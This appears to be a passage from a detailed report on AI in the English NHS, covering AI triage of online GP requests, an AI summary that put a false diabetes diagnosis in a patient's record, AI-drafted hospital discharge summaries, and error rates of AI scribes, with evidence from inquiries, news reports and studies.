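Unflagged requests carry the opposite risk, that staff will assume they can all wait. Only one in 442 is urgent, so a member of staff could read them for days without finding an urgent one. But 20 of them come from patients who need help quickly, a tenth of all urgent cases. These patients may be worse off than they would have been without the tool, because up to 1,160 flagged requests have moved ahead of theirs.

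Practices must eventually read the unflagged requests to answer them, so the main question is how soon. If someone who can recognise warning signs quickly read every form on the day it arrived, this would limit how long those 20 patients wait, but it would also reduce the time the tool saves. Checking only a small sample would not be enough, because a random sample of 500 unflagged requests would have about a one-in-three chance of containing no urgent cases.

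The results change with the share of urgent requests. If 6.5% of requests were urgent, as staff recorded in Patchs, about 38% of the same tool's flags would be correct, but it would miss 65 urgent requests instead of 20. In a test set where half the requests were urgent, 90% of its flags would be correct, so the test would greatly overstate how often flags are correct in an ordinary inbox. TelcoNews UK reported on a pilot of a new AI model trained on a "balanced" collection of Patchs requests. If the balancing raised the share of urgent requests, the model would need testing on an ordinary week's requests before a practice could know how far to trust its flags.

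### The 2024 investigation of online consultation tools

HSSIB's 2024 investigation examined the online forms that AI triage tools depend on, after patients and practice staff raised concerns about the forms. Investigators visited practices, held focus groups with patients, met five software developers and consulted national bodies and academics. They also looked for cases in the national system for serious incidents and in coroners' reports on preventing future deaths.

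Most of the tools did not use AI. HSSIB saw AI triage advice in several of them, and Brown and colleagues found it in five of the 33 online consultation systems in the NHS. The investigation's findings on harm are therefore mainly about web forms and how practices handle them.

In official records, HSSIB found a limited number of serious incidents from general practice, only a few of which mentioned remote care, and a small number of coroners' reports. GPs, patients and academics described more harm than these records showed. HSSIB heard several possible explanations, including that staff did not recognise or report incidents, that some practices had only recently started using the tools, and that cautious GPs prevented harm. Caution probably explains some of the gap, since some GPs insisted on seeing or speaking to every patient who sent an online request. Under-reporting, which practice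 staff acknowledged, probably explains some of the rest.

Many of the problems HSSIB found would also affect AI triage. Some patients struggled to describe their symptoms in writing, and others gave inaccurate answers to get the outcome they wanted, which GPs called "gaming" the tool. In several cases staff had copied a request into the wrong patient's record. GPs said working through long lists of requests caused "decision fatigue", which made them more likely to miss something. Where a tool did include AI, staff had a mixed understanding of what it did and how accurate it was. Staff can't make a well-informed decision about how closely to check the tool's flags without knowing roughly how many are false.

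HSSIB recommended that NHS England evaluate the risks online consultation tools pose to patients. It also recommended that NHS England make sure integrated care boards, the regional bodies that plan and fund NHS care, help practices introduce the tools.

NHS England replied that it recognised the importance of an evaluation but was "not funded" to carry one out directly, according to HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*. It planned to explore ways of commissioning one by autumn 2025. It also promised a better process by the same date for reviewing products already in use, and new versions of its clinical safety standards, which suppliers and NHS organisations must follow, by autumn 2026. It warned that the government's plan to abolish NHS England might affect this work.

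NHS England also said it had reviewed how one online consultation tool gained approval and had found the process robust under current procedures. This review was much narrower than the one HSSIB recommended. Urgent requests can still go unread when a tool has passed every required check, especially if the practice is short of staff.

### A death after a three-day delay

One coroner's case shows how a request can go unanswered for days even without AI. On 14 November 2023 Allan Hamilton emailed his GP practice in Greater Manchester to say he was having difficulty breathing and wanted advice. The practice replied on 17 November, asking whether he still needed an appointment. Two days later someone found him unresponsive at home. He had died of pneumonia.

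In *Allan Hamilton*, senior coroner Alison Mutch (2024) concluded that Hamilton would probably not have died when he did if he had seen a doctor on 14 November. She found that the practice had no system for tracking emails like his and no clear way of sorting them by urgency. The inquest heard that electronic contact is only effective if practices check for messages regularly, keep an audit trail and have medically qualified staff do the triage.

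The Pike Practice, whose name is unrelated to the invented Mrs Pike, disputed part of this account in its *SSP Response to Regulation 28* (2024). It stressed that Mr Hamilton had sent an ordinary email instead of using its online consultation form. It said it had never used email for triage or encouraged patients to rely on it, and that he should have called the emergency services or at least phoned the practice. Its automatic reply asked patients to use the form for appointments, but also said the practice aimed to answer emails within 48 hours, a target it missed by 24 hours.

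The practice has since changed the automatic reply to tell patients with symptoms such as shortness of breath or chest pain to call 999, and it audits its response times every month. These changes are useful, but a patient who misjudges how ill he is may ignore an automatic message.

In a reply to the coroner, the care minister said individual practices are responsible for managing emails (Department of Health and Social Care, 2024). Under their NHS contract, practices must respond appropriately on the day a patient makes contact, or the next day if the contact comes in the afternoon. Under national guidance from May 2024, they should also combine clinical requests from phone calls and online forms into a single flow for assessment, but the guidance does not specifically cover emails.

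The AI triage tool Patchs recognises many descriptions of breathlessness, so it would probably have flagged Mr Hamilton's message within seconds if he had sent it through a Patchs form. But he sent an email, which a tool that processes only submitted forms would have missed. A practice that buys such a tool still has to make sure someone reads everything that arrives by other routes.

Speaking to a person does not guarantee safe triage either. After 22-month-old Hailey Thompson died of sepsis at the end of 2022, another coroner raised concerns about remote call centres and unclear triage guidance for the staff who direct patients to care. Her practice belonged to SSP Health, which also ran Mr Hamilton's, according to Pulse's *Coroner concerns over large GP provider’s use of ‘call centres’*. These deaths do not show how often triage fails, and the Patchs data are a better guide to the usual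 delay.

### Arguments for and against AI triage

Supporters argue that AI triage helps staff see urgent requests sooner. This is plausible because software can process a form at 3am or when 60 others arrive in the same hour, and even a tool with many false alarms leaves staff far fewer requests to check first. Before the practice opens, it can also show a patient a message to call an ambulance. Whether patients get treatment sooner depends on what staff do with the flags, so the Manchester and Cambridge trial measures delays as well as accuracy.

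Another benefit is shorter phone queues, including for patients who never use the app. Murray told LBC that people who choose the AI tool free up staff for those who would rather call, and the Sussex data are consistent with this. But HSSIB cites case studies in which practices also reduced phone calls with online consultation tools, most of which have no AI. Some of the fall in Sussex may have come from giving patients another way to get in touch. A fair test of the AI would compare it with a good online form.

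Pulse reported that NHS England also argues general practice cannot meet rising demand in other ways because the "money isn't there". This is a reason to try new tools, but if a tool sends many patients to the wrong service, practices and emergency departments will have to see them again.

A common objection is that patients misreport their symptoms. Dennis Reed of Silver Voices, a group that campaigns for older people, warned that this might happen when people are in pain or confused, according to UKNIP. Patients also leave things out on the phone, but a receptionist can hear that a caller is struggling to finish a sentence. Follow-up questions and photos may provide some of the information lost without a call. The Royal College of Nursing supports the technology's potential but wants qualified professionals to make the final decisions. This would help most if those professionals can contact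 patients when their answers are inconsistent.

Digital exclusion is harder to solve with better software. HSSIB met patients who could not afford a smartphone, could not read the questions easily or found the forms too confusing to finish. Some practices told patients to ask a relative for help, which could mean telling a son or daughter about an embarrassing or frightening symptom. NHS England's decision to keep phone lines open is essential, but patients also have to know about it. In several parts of the country, HSSIB found people who wrongly believed they now had to go online to get care from their practice, and some had gone without medical advice they needed.

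Patients who rarely use online forms contribute little to AI training data, so the tools may work less well for them. *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care* says that nobody knows how accurate AI triage is or whether it treats all patients fairly.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) also describes the evidence from primary care as limited, with much of the research coming from hospitals. It cites accuracy figures of about 48% to 90% for digital symptom checkers, a range too wide for a practice to learn much about any one product. Evidence on triage by receptionists is also incomplete, so the lack of good studies doesn't show that AI is worse than current practice, but it does make a national launch difficult to justify on safety grounds.

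Shaw and colleagues are evaluating AI triage in the NHS and expect to finish by the end of January 2027, more than a year before the NHS App tool is due to reach all users. They are interviewing patients and staff, observing practices and holding workshops. This should reveal problems that counting phone calls would miss, such as patients giving up halfway through or receptionists taking on extra work. A later version of their plan, *The use of artificial intelligence to support navigation and triage*, adds a framework for monitoring the tools over time. But interviews and workshops cannot measure how many urgent requests the app's tool misses.

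NHS England could find that out while clinicians are still reviewing all of the tool's advice. It could ask other clinicians to rate a random sample of requests without seeing what the tool recommended, and compare their ratings with the tool's recommendations. If 2% of requests are urgent, a sample of 10,000 would include about 200 urgent ones, enough to distinguish a tool that misses 5% of urgent requests from one that misses 15%.

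## AI summaries of hospital care: how a false diagnosis entered a patient's record

After a hospital stay, the hospital sends the patient's GP a discharge summary, a letter covering the diagnosis, test results, treatment and follow-up. Staff at the practice add the important parts to the patient's record. Some AI tools now draft the hospital's letter, and others summarise it when it reaches the practice. Unlike an urgency rating, which matters only until someone has seen the patient, a diagnosis can stay in the record for life.

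### The London case, step by step

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports on a healthy London man in his mid-twenties whose medical record wrongly said he had diabetes and probable heart disease. Fortune, Nolan's magazine, reviewed the records.

The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around that time, his GP practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health, to process a document about him. Annie suggests a summary and diagnosis codes for the documents a practice receives, and a staff member reviews the suggestions before filing.

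Annie's summary described chest pain and shortness of breath, and attributed them to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also included a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes from late the previous year and a list of the patient's medicines with their doses. The patient had none of these symptoms or conditions, and the summary did not mention tonsillitis. The hospital named in the document, "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City, was invented, as were its address and postcode.

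That address looks like filler text from a sample letter. The software may have produced an example document instead of summarising a real one, perhaps because the scan it received was blank or unreadable. Language models are known to do something similar when their instructions include an example. NHS England warns of "template leakage", in which a model invents content to match the example, in a case study for the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection of developers' tests from MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator. This explanation is unconfirmed because Anima did not respond to Nolan's questions.

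A medical summariser at the practice then reviewed the draft. Trained administrators often do this job, although Nolan notes that tools in Annie's device class need a clinician to review their output. Dr Matthew Noble, who represented the NHS, said the summariser spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version", so the false summary went into the record.

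The man later received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, a regular check for damage that diabetes can do to the back of the eye. Nolan presumes that the false summary led to the invitation, but nobody has published an account of the steps between them.

He opened the letter, worried for a while and decided it must be an administrative error. By chance he had a routine blood test the next day. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his notes together. He then asked for his full record and found that the diabetes diagnosis had come from an entry with a basic provenance tag, "generated by Annie AI".

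The man was also well placed to notice the error, because diabetes and heart disease are uncommon in healthy people his age. A 70-year-old with high blood pressure might have assumed a recent blood test had found diabetes and gone to the screening. An NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never know anything was wrong.

### Human error or a design fault

Noble called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said the practice made limited, supervised use of AI, and that Anima's product only suggested codes and a summary to a human reviewer, who had to check every document before filing it.

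It is hard to know whether the error was a one-off. The practice learned of it because a letter reached a patient who knew it was wrong. Any other draft saved by mistake would look like an ordinary entry. The practice could search its records for other summaries from "Health City" in minutes, but to find less obvious errors it would have to compare a sample of filed summaries with the original letters.

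The NHS worker who spoke to Nolan disagreed with Noble, saying that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. This view is reasonable because people in GP practices get interrupted all day, and a review step that fails whenever someone gets interrupted has a design fault. By Noble's account, the human summariser did the harder task of finding the mistakes, which most of the physicians in the planted-error experiment failed to do, but lost the correction while saving.

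Software can prevent that kind of loss fairly easily. It could save edits automatically, remove the option to file the original once someone starts editing it, or show the final text before filing. Automatically checking the hospital's name and postcode against a list of real hospitals would probably have stopped this summary before any staff saw it.

Both explanations can be true, since the software made the person's mistake easy to make and hard to notice. But a practice that blames human error will probably remind its staff to be careful, whereas changing the software's save function would protect patients at every practice that uses it.

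The case also affects how researchers should measure the detection rate. If they had only asked this summariser to mark the errors in the draft, they would have recorded a success and missed the failure, which was visible only in the version that entered the record.

### How a filed error spreads

Practices use the diagnosis codes in their records to build disease registers (lists of patients with a particular condition) and to decide who needs a regular check. The eye screening service also uses the diabetes codes in GP records to find people to invite. After someone files a diabetes code, the invitation can go out without anyone rechecking whether the patient has diabetes. Annie suggests codes as well as text, so someone who saves carelessly could file both at once.

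The diagnosis can then reach other organisations. When a GP refers a patient, the record system often adds the patient's conditions and medicines to the letter automatically. A hospital doctor may copy that list into an admission note, and a colleague may copy it again the next day. Copying saves time and preserves important facts such as allergies, but it also preserves errors and makes them look better supported. A doctor who finds diabetes in the referral letter, the admission note and the screening record may treat these as three separate pieces of evidence, although all three come from one incorrect summary.

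AI summaries can add further copies of an error. Medical Brief describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that analysed more than a million prompts to see whether language models would reject or repeat false medical statements. Some leading systems could repeat false information if it was written in realistic medical language. Annie's summary was written in realistic medical language, apart from its address.

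Safeguards against fabrication can miss a false diagnosis that is already in a patient's notes. Safe Summarisation, the hospital tool in NHS England's case study for the MHRA, extracts exact quotes from the notes and then writes a summary from them. An automatic text match checks that each quote appears in the notes, which should catch a diagnosis that the model made up. But if an earlier tool had made up the diagnosis and a clinician had copied it into the notes, the quote would pass the check.

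NHS England ran the tool 500 times on the same set of artificial notes, and every summary got a perfect score for groundedness, meaning how well the notes support the summary. A summary that repeated a false diagnosis from the notes would also get a perfect score, because the test compares the summary with the notes and not with the patient's actual condition.

The completeness score varied widely across the 500 runs. Some of this variation may come from the scoring, which relied on a language model that NHS England had not yet calibrated. But if summaries do leave out different things each time, the losses will accumulate when one summary is made from another. Suppose each summary keeps 90% of the important facts in its source. After three rounds, about 73% remain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A normal blood sugar result, which would make a doctor doubt the diabetes diagnosis, could be among the lost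 facts.

Expressions of doubt are also easy to lose. NHS England points out that small differences in wording, such as "likely" and "confirmed", can change the meaning of clinical text. Annie's summary said "likely angina". The next letter might drop "likely", and a tool that processes the letter could then suggest the code for angina.

### Why correcting the first entry may leave the copies

A practice that discovers a false diagnosis can correct its own record, but most copies elsewhere have no link to the original entry and stay unchanged until someone finds them. The table shows where a false diabetes diagnosis could end up.

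| Location | How it gets there | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice's diabetes register | The system builds the list from codes | Remove the code or mark it as an error |
| Eye screening list | The service receives details from the GP record | Check that the service has updated its list |
| Hospital record | A referral letter includes the diagnosis | Ask the hospital to amend its record |
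| Later clinical notes | Staff copy from the letter or an older note | Search for each copy and amend it |
| New AI summary | The tool draws on any of the above | Correct the summary and its source |

Removing the code corrects the register but leaves any mention of diabetes elsewhere in the notes. If the hospital later sends a discharge summary that still mentions diabetes, the practice's AI tool may suggest the code again. As with Mrs Pike's false thrombosis, checking the suggestion against its source would not expose the error.

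A visible correction protects the patient better than deleting the false diagnosis without a note. If the record reads "does not have diabetes; entered in error from an AI summary", the next clinician has a reason to question a letter that lists diabetes. A list of everyone who received the false information would also help, although it takes time to compile and patients may have to ask for it.

Developers could also limit what their tools draw on. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues removed existing discharge summaries from the notes before asking a model to write new ones, so that they could use the old summaries in their evaluation. In live use, the same step would stop a tool from building on earlier summaries of the stay. Excluding every old letter would go too far for patients with long histories,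 because those letters may be the only account of an operation or a drug reaction. Labelling AI text in the record would let tools exclude that text and keep the rest.

### How often records are wrong anyway

Medical records contained plenty of errors before practices adopted these tools. Healthwatch England commissioned a representative survey of 1,800 adults in March 2025, and 23% said they had noticed inaccurate or missing details in their records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. The survey counted errors from any cause, and Healthwatch mainly blamed inaccurate notetaking by staff and poor links between services.

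Missing information was the most common problem. Of the people who had noticed errors, 29% said the record left out a condition that a clinician had diagnosed, 16% found wrong information about their medicines, and 9% found a condition they did not have. This last error is the closest match to the London patient's, and about 2% of all the adults in the survey reported it.

Among people who had noticed an error in their records, 13% said they had missed important tests or treatment because of it and 10% said they had received the wrong medication. Another 13% reported problems outside healthcare, for example with insurance or benefit claims. These are patients' own accounts, and some people may have misunderstood their records. But the true number of errors is probably higher, because people can't report mistakes they haven't seen, and many never read their records.

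Any judgement of AI summaries should take this baseline into account. The London case shows that an AI tool can put a false diagnosis in a record, but not whether such tools do so more often than people. A practice could find out by auditing summaries from before and after it introduced the tool. The baseline also means that AI tools will often work from records that already contain errors. A reader commenting on a Digital Health News article made the same point, giving the example of a patient whose record wrongly says he is blind.

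### The discharge summary tool at Chelsea and Westminster

Chelsea and Westminster, a hospital trust in London, has used an AI tool to draft discharge summaries since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). The tool runs on the Federated Data Platform, NHS England's system for connecting data across hospitals. By April 2026 another NHS trust, Central and North West London, was also using it, and a national rollout is planned. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reports that the tool uses the Claude and ChatGPT models and is the first AI medical device with NHS England as its manufacturer.

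The tool uses notes, diagnoses, test results and other details from the hospital record to draft the narrative part of the letter, which tells the GP what happened during the stay. According to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), clinicians still write the sections on changes to medicines, what staff told the patient, and safety netting (advice on what to do if symptoms return or get worse). Keeping medicines out of the draft is sensible because a wrong dose can harm a patient quickly.

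A clinician edits and signs off the draft before the letter goes to the patient and the GP. When the developers demonstrated the tool to an advisory group of patient organisations, professional bodies and regulators, the draft included references to the clinical notes. References make fabrications easier to catch, because the reviewer can look up the source of a surprising statement, but they do little to reveal omissions. Group members raised the risk of omissions, according to NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025). The developers replied that the tool had several validation steps to reduce it.

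### Doctors' objections and NHS England's replies

The tool is a Class I medical device, the class for low-risk products. Annie was also Class I at the time of the London error, and Anima was already seeking the stricter Class 2a. A GP in the advisory group questioned the tool's classification in September 2025, and the developers said they were still in talks with the regulator. A member from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, raised it again in April 2026. The team replied that NHS England's regulatory staff had confirmed Class I in January 2025, and said it had also discussed the matter with the regulator. NHS England is also the tool's manufacturer, so its staff's confirmation was not independent.

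The BMA also doubts that general-purpose language models are suitable for clinical documents at all. Chelsea and Westminster's team replied that clinicians had led the project from the start, that the tool supports administrative drafting, and that the doctor who signs remains accountable. Clinical leadership should help, but "administrative" understates the task. Choosing which of 40 notes a GP needs to know about is a clinical judgement, and the AI's draft is a first attempt at it.

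BMA policy also calls for AI-generated records to be clearly identifiable and for patients to give explicit consent. NHS England's team said it was exploring ways to trace and document the AI's involvement. The London patient's experience is a good reason to do this before a wider rollout.

The Royal College of GPs wants an independent evaluation showing that the tool is at least as safe as current practice. Its chair, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, told Digital Health News that the evaluation should include testing in high-pressure settings and that the findings should be public. The hospital's team reports time savings of 30–40%, better summaries and no safety issues in its audits after discharge. These results are encouraging, but they come from the tool's developers, and the audits could have missed rare errors if they covered few summaries.

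A representative of the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' information, worried that clinicians would check less carefully as they got used to the tool. The team plans to audit samples over time and monitor how long clinicians spend reviewing and how much they edit. It would add controls where it sees signs of unsafe use in these figures.

NHS England's case study for the MHRA shows how hard such figures are to interpret. Safe Summarisation, which runs on the same platform, lets users accept, edit or rewrite each section and gives them a list of points to check. NHS England meant to test ways of detecting over-reliance, but ran short of time and had no established users. A related project did track "edit depth", the number of changes a user makes before accepting a summary. According to the case study, a fall in edit depth could mean that users have become tired or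 that the drafts have improved. Planting a few errors in test drafts would help distinguish between these explanations. A save like the one in the London case would probably count as zero edits, even though the reviewer had found the mistakes.

The member from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was more supportive and said the greater risk came from clinicians using AI tools that the NHS doesn't control. Delay carries that risk, because a doctor who pastes notes into a public chatbot leaves the hospital with no draft to audit. This is a reason to give doctors an approved tool, but not evidence that this one is ready for every hospital.

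The tool was also in use before its data protection impact assessment was finished. NHS England (2026) said in January that the assessment was late because the project was complex and resources were stretched over Christmas. In April the team said it could not finalise the assessment until the tool reached the pilot stage, although, according to Digital Health News, staff at Chelsea and Westminster had already been using the tool for about eight months. Meanwhile, a leaked memo from 31 March announced plans to "accelerate our AI roadmap", including support for discharge, according to Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026).

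### Imperial's study of 1,294 hospital stays

The largest British comparison so far comes from Imperial College London, where researchers built a separate drafting tool with OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini. They used AI-generated summaries for half of 1,294 real hospital stays and the clinicians' original summaries for the rest. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries assessed the summaries without knowing which ones were AI-generated.

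The doctors approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. Each half had 647 stays, so about 52 AI summaries and 194 clinician summaries did not meet that standard. The doctors also rated the AI summaries higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, and found them less likely to contain potentially harmful errors or omissions.

Doctors thought nearly a third of their colleagues' summaries needed more than minor changes. The Royal College of GPs has asked for a tool at least as safe as current practice, but on this evidence that standard may not be very high.

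The AI summaries still contained some incorrect information, and the approval rate does not show how much. "Minor changes" could mean correcting a spelling or deleting a diagnosis the patient never had. Both edits take about as long, but the false diagnosis matters far more if a busy doctor overlooks it.

A smaller study by the same group shows how approval and accuracy can differ. Imperial says its results appeared in the journal *JMIR AI*, but the paper in that journal, by Carenzo and colleagues, describes an earlier test with GPT-4 on 52 hospital stays. The researchers used 43 stays to develop their instructions to the model and kept nine for the final test. They asked doctors whether they would sign their name to each summary.

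Doctors would have signed eight of the nine summaries, some after minor changes, but they judged the account of the hospital stay accurate in only seven. They would therefore have signed at least one summary they had judged inaccurate, perhaps after a minor correction. With nine cases, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly 100%, so the study's method is more useful than its percentages.

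The study also revealed some practical causes of omissions. The model's standard content filter blocked notes with language it classed as violent, so the team had to change the settings. If a hospital had not noticed this, the draft summary for a patient who had been in a fight could have been missing or incomplete. Some records were too long for the model to process at once. The team split these into five overlapping parts and had the model remove repeated information before it wrote the summary, a step that could also have removed something important.

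### Evidence from other hospitals

American results are less favourable to AI than Imperial's. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians in San Francisco compared AI and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which were which. Overall quality was similar, but the AI summaries were more likely to contain errors, though most of the errors had little potential for harm.

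In a Stanford test of AI summaries in live care, physicians used the AI's text in 57% of discharges, according to TechTarget. A review of 100 AI summaries found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. If those rates held at a hospital that discharges 1,000 patients a month, clinicians would have to catch omissions in about 250 drafts each month. Only about 20 would contain hallucinations, though one of those could be as bad as the London summary.

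The Stanford results also cast some doubt on estimates of time saved. More than 65% of clinicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Chelsea and Westminster's figure of 30–40% may be right, but a figure based on timing the work would be more convincing than one based on asking staff.

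The studies used different models, instructions and patients, so it's not surprising that they disagree. Updating a single tool can also change its output. When NHS England replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Safe Summarisation, the summaries became more complete but harder to read, apparently because the newer model included more information. Imperial's 92% therefore applies to one version of one tool, and Chelsea and Westminster would need to repeat its own tests whenever it changes models.

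Most of these comparisons also assess the AI's draft, but GPs receive the version that a clinician has reviewed. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial with simulated patients, compared clinician-reviewed AI drafts with documents written by clinicians alone and by AI alone. The reviewed drafts had the highest overall scores, averaging 7.8 out of 10 for discharge summaries. The unreviewed drafts scored lowest in most categories, although their potential for harm was similar to that of the clinicians' own summaries. This is good evidence that review can improve a draft. A trial on a real ward would also show how often clinicians are interrupted during review and file the wrong version.

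## AI scribes in the English NHS: error rates and mistakes found by patients

Doctors can check a discharge summary against the hospital's written notes. An AI scribe's note is based on a conversation, so once the organisation deletes the recording, only the people who were in the room can tell whether the note is right. In England, patients have found some of the mistakes that clinicians missed.

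### The rollout and the time it is meant to save

NHS England first published guidance on scribes in April 2025. In January 2026 it urged health services to adopt them and published a registry of the first 19 suppliers, as Healthwatch reported. By summer 2026, 27 different scribes were in use across the health service in England, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the registry may have grown since January and one supplier can sell several products.

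The main argument for the rollout is that scribes save time. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) summarises the evaluation behind the rollout, which covered more than 17,000 patient encounters in hospitals, GP practices, mental health services and ambulance teams. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and each consultation took two to three minutes less. The government also cites a study by Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, which estimated that emergency departments could see 9,259 more patients a day in the time scribes save. That estimate is more speculative, because doctors can use a few spare minutes to see more patients only if beds, scans and nurses are also available.

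Hassey and Gooch do not dispute the evaluation's figures, but they are concerned because GPs think a case through partly by writing the note. If they are right, a GP who only checks a finished note does less of that thinking and may also be less likely to notice the note's errors.

NHS England and the MHRA told NHS leaders in a 2026 letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, that national support for adopting AI scribes will begin in outpatient clinics and then expand to other settings. The letter also gives the MHRA's view that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices.

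### What self-certification checks

Suppliers on the registry certify their own compliance with NHS England's requirements and provide supporting evidence, which NHS organisations can read before they buy. NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" and does not endorse any of the suppliers. These checks can confirm that a supplier has filled in the forms and attached the documents, but not that its scribe writes accurate notes.

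The requirements are sensible. Suppliers have to complete the NHS's standard assessment for digital tools, show evidence of benefit in the kind of NHS setting where they want to sell, explain how they monitor performance, and build in safeguards against misuse. Having all this in one place saves buyers work and gives them written claims to hold the supplier to. But the evidence comes from the supplier, which profits from the sale, and buyers who want it verified have to arrange that themselves.

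NHS England leaves much of the safety work to the buyer. An organisation that adopts a scribe has to keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm patients and the controls against each. It should also collect its own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer, and confirm that the product works for patients with different accents. A large hospital trust may have staff who can do this, but a GP practice with four doctors probably doesn't. NHS England suggests that organisations without the right skills ask their integrated care board for help.

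### The errors that reached patients

Healthwatch England began its research on scribes after patients told local Healthwatch branches that the tools were putting errors in their records. The Next Web describes four of the cases:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage found in conditions such as multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had demyelination.
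- One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine.
- Another recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

The first two mistakes are wrong details, the third is an omission and the fourth is a fabrication. The Prozac note seems to contradict The Next Web's comment that nobody in these cases was misled by a hallucinated fact.

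The published accounts don't identify who found each of these four errors, although The Next Web reports that patients often notice such mistakes. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a fifth case, in which a patient spotted a wrong diagnosis in their summary because they were a health professional. Staff eventually corrected the record but told the patient the mistake was a typo. If they also logged it as a typo, nobody reviewing incidents would connect it with the scribe.

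Someone without medical training might well have believed that diagnosis. A patient could more easily have caught the missing migraine instruction, if they remembered what the consultant had said and compared it with the letter. Patients are therefore more likely to catch some errors than others, and they usually see the text only after a clinician has approved it.

Some patients may face a higher risk of errors and find them harder to correct. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch that AI-generated notes in the NHS App did not match what they remembered or had meant to say. Patients also worried about how well scribes would work for people with regional accents and people whose first language isn't English. NHS England accepts that scribes may work less well for these groups.

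These individual accounts can't give an error rate. Healthwatch collected 44 stories through a survey that anyone could answer, and people who have had a bad experience have more reason to write in. On the other hand, many patients never read their notes, so they can't report mistakes in them. One patient said the letter to their GP was more accurate than earlier ones had sometimes been.

### Whether patients know a scribe is there

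Healthwatch also commissioned a nationally representative YouGov poll of 4,039 adults, conducted in April 2026. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of them probably saw a clinician who didn't use one. Others may have had their appointment recorded by a scribe without knowing, like the patient who told Healthwatch they found out by chance a few days later.

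Patients don't have to give explicit consent to a scribe, but NHS England considers openness about its use essential, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). However, Healthwatch reports that 81% of respondents would like staff to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent. Telling patients is also a simple safety measure, because patients who know that software wrote the note have a reason to read it and can mention the scribe when they report a mistake.

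In the poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output. Respondents were almost evenly split on the rollout, with 38% in support and 37% opposed, but nearly twice as many were strongly opposed (21%) as strongly in favour (11%).

Comfort also depended on the subject: 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% when talking about mental health and 23% when talking about domestic abuse. Some patients may not raise these subjects when a scribe is in use. No audit could find the resulting gap in the record, because the recording would have the same gap.

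### Counting errors by sentence

Researchers have estimated how often AI-written notes contain errors by checking them against transcripts. In one of the largest such studies, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They did this 18 times with different instructions or methods, producing 25 notes each time and 450 in total.

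Fifty doctors then labelled the text. Two of them checked each note and marked every sentence that the transcript didn't support. They also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

The doctors found unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.5%) and judged 44% of these errors major. Asgari and colleagues call all 191 hallucinations, but classify only 82 as fabrications. Another 56 were negations, in which the note contradicts a relevant fact, as the demyelination letter did. The doctors also found 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.5%) and judged 17% of them major.

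A rate of 1.5% sounds like one bad note in 67, but it refers to sentences, and the average note had 29 of them. If each sentence had a 1.5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, the share of notes with at least one would be:

1 − 0.985²⁹ ≈ 35%

The true share in the study was probably somewhat lower, because the errors were clustered. In one experiment, the model had to break the transcript into separate facts before writing the note from them. This backfired, and the 25 notes it produced contained 54 of the 191 errors.

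The omission rate is even easier to misread because its denominator is every sentence in the transcript, including the many that don't belong in a note, such as greetings and remarks about parking. The notes averaged about 3.8 omissions each, 0.6 of them major.

Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a patient was more likely to be affected by something the note left out. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, which is true of any single error because a larger share of hallucinations were major.

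The study provides little evidence about the accuracy of any scribe now on sale. It tested an older model on written transcripts, so it did not measure errors in speech recognition, and its headline error rates are averages across good and bad sets of instructions. The best set produced no major omissions and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. All the authors worked for Tortus AI and took the starting instructions from its product, so they were evaluating their own employer's work. They partly offset this by publishing those instructions in full.

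### Counting errors by note

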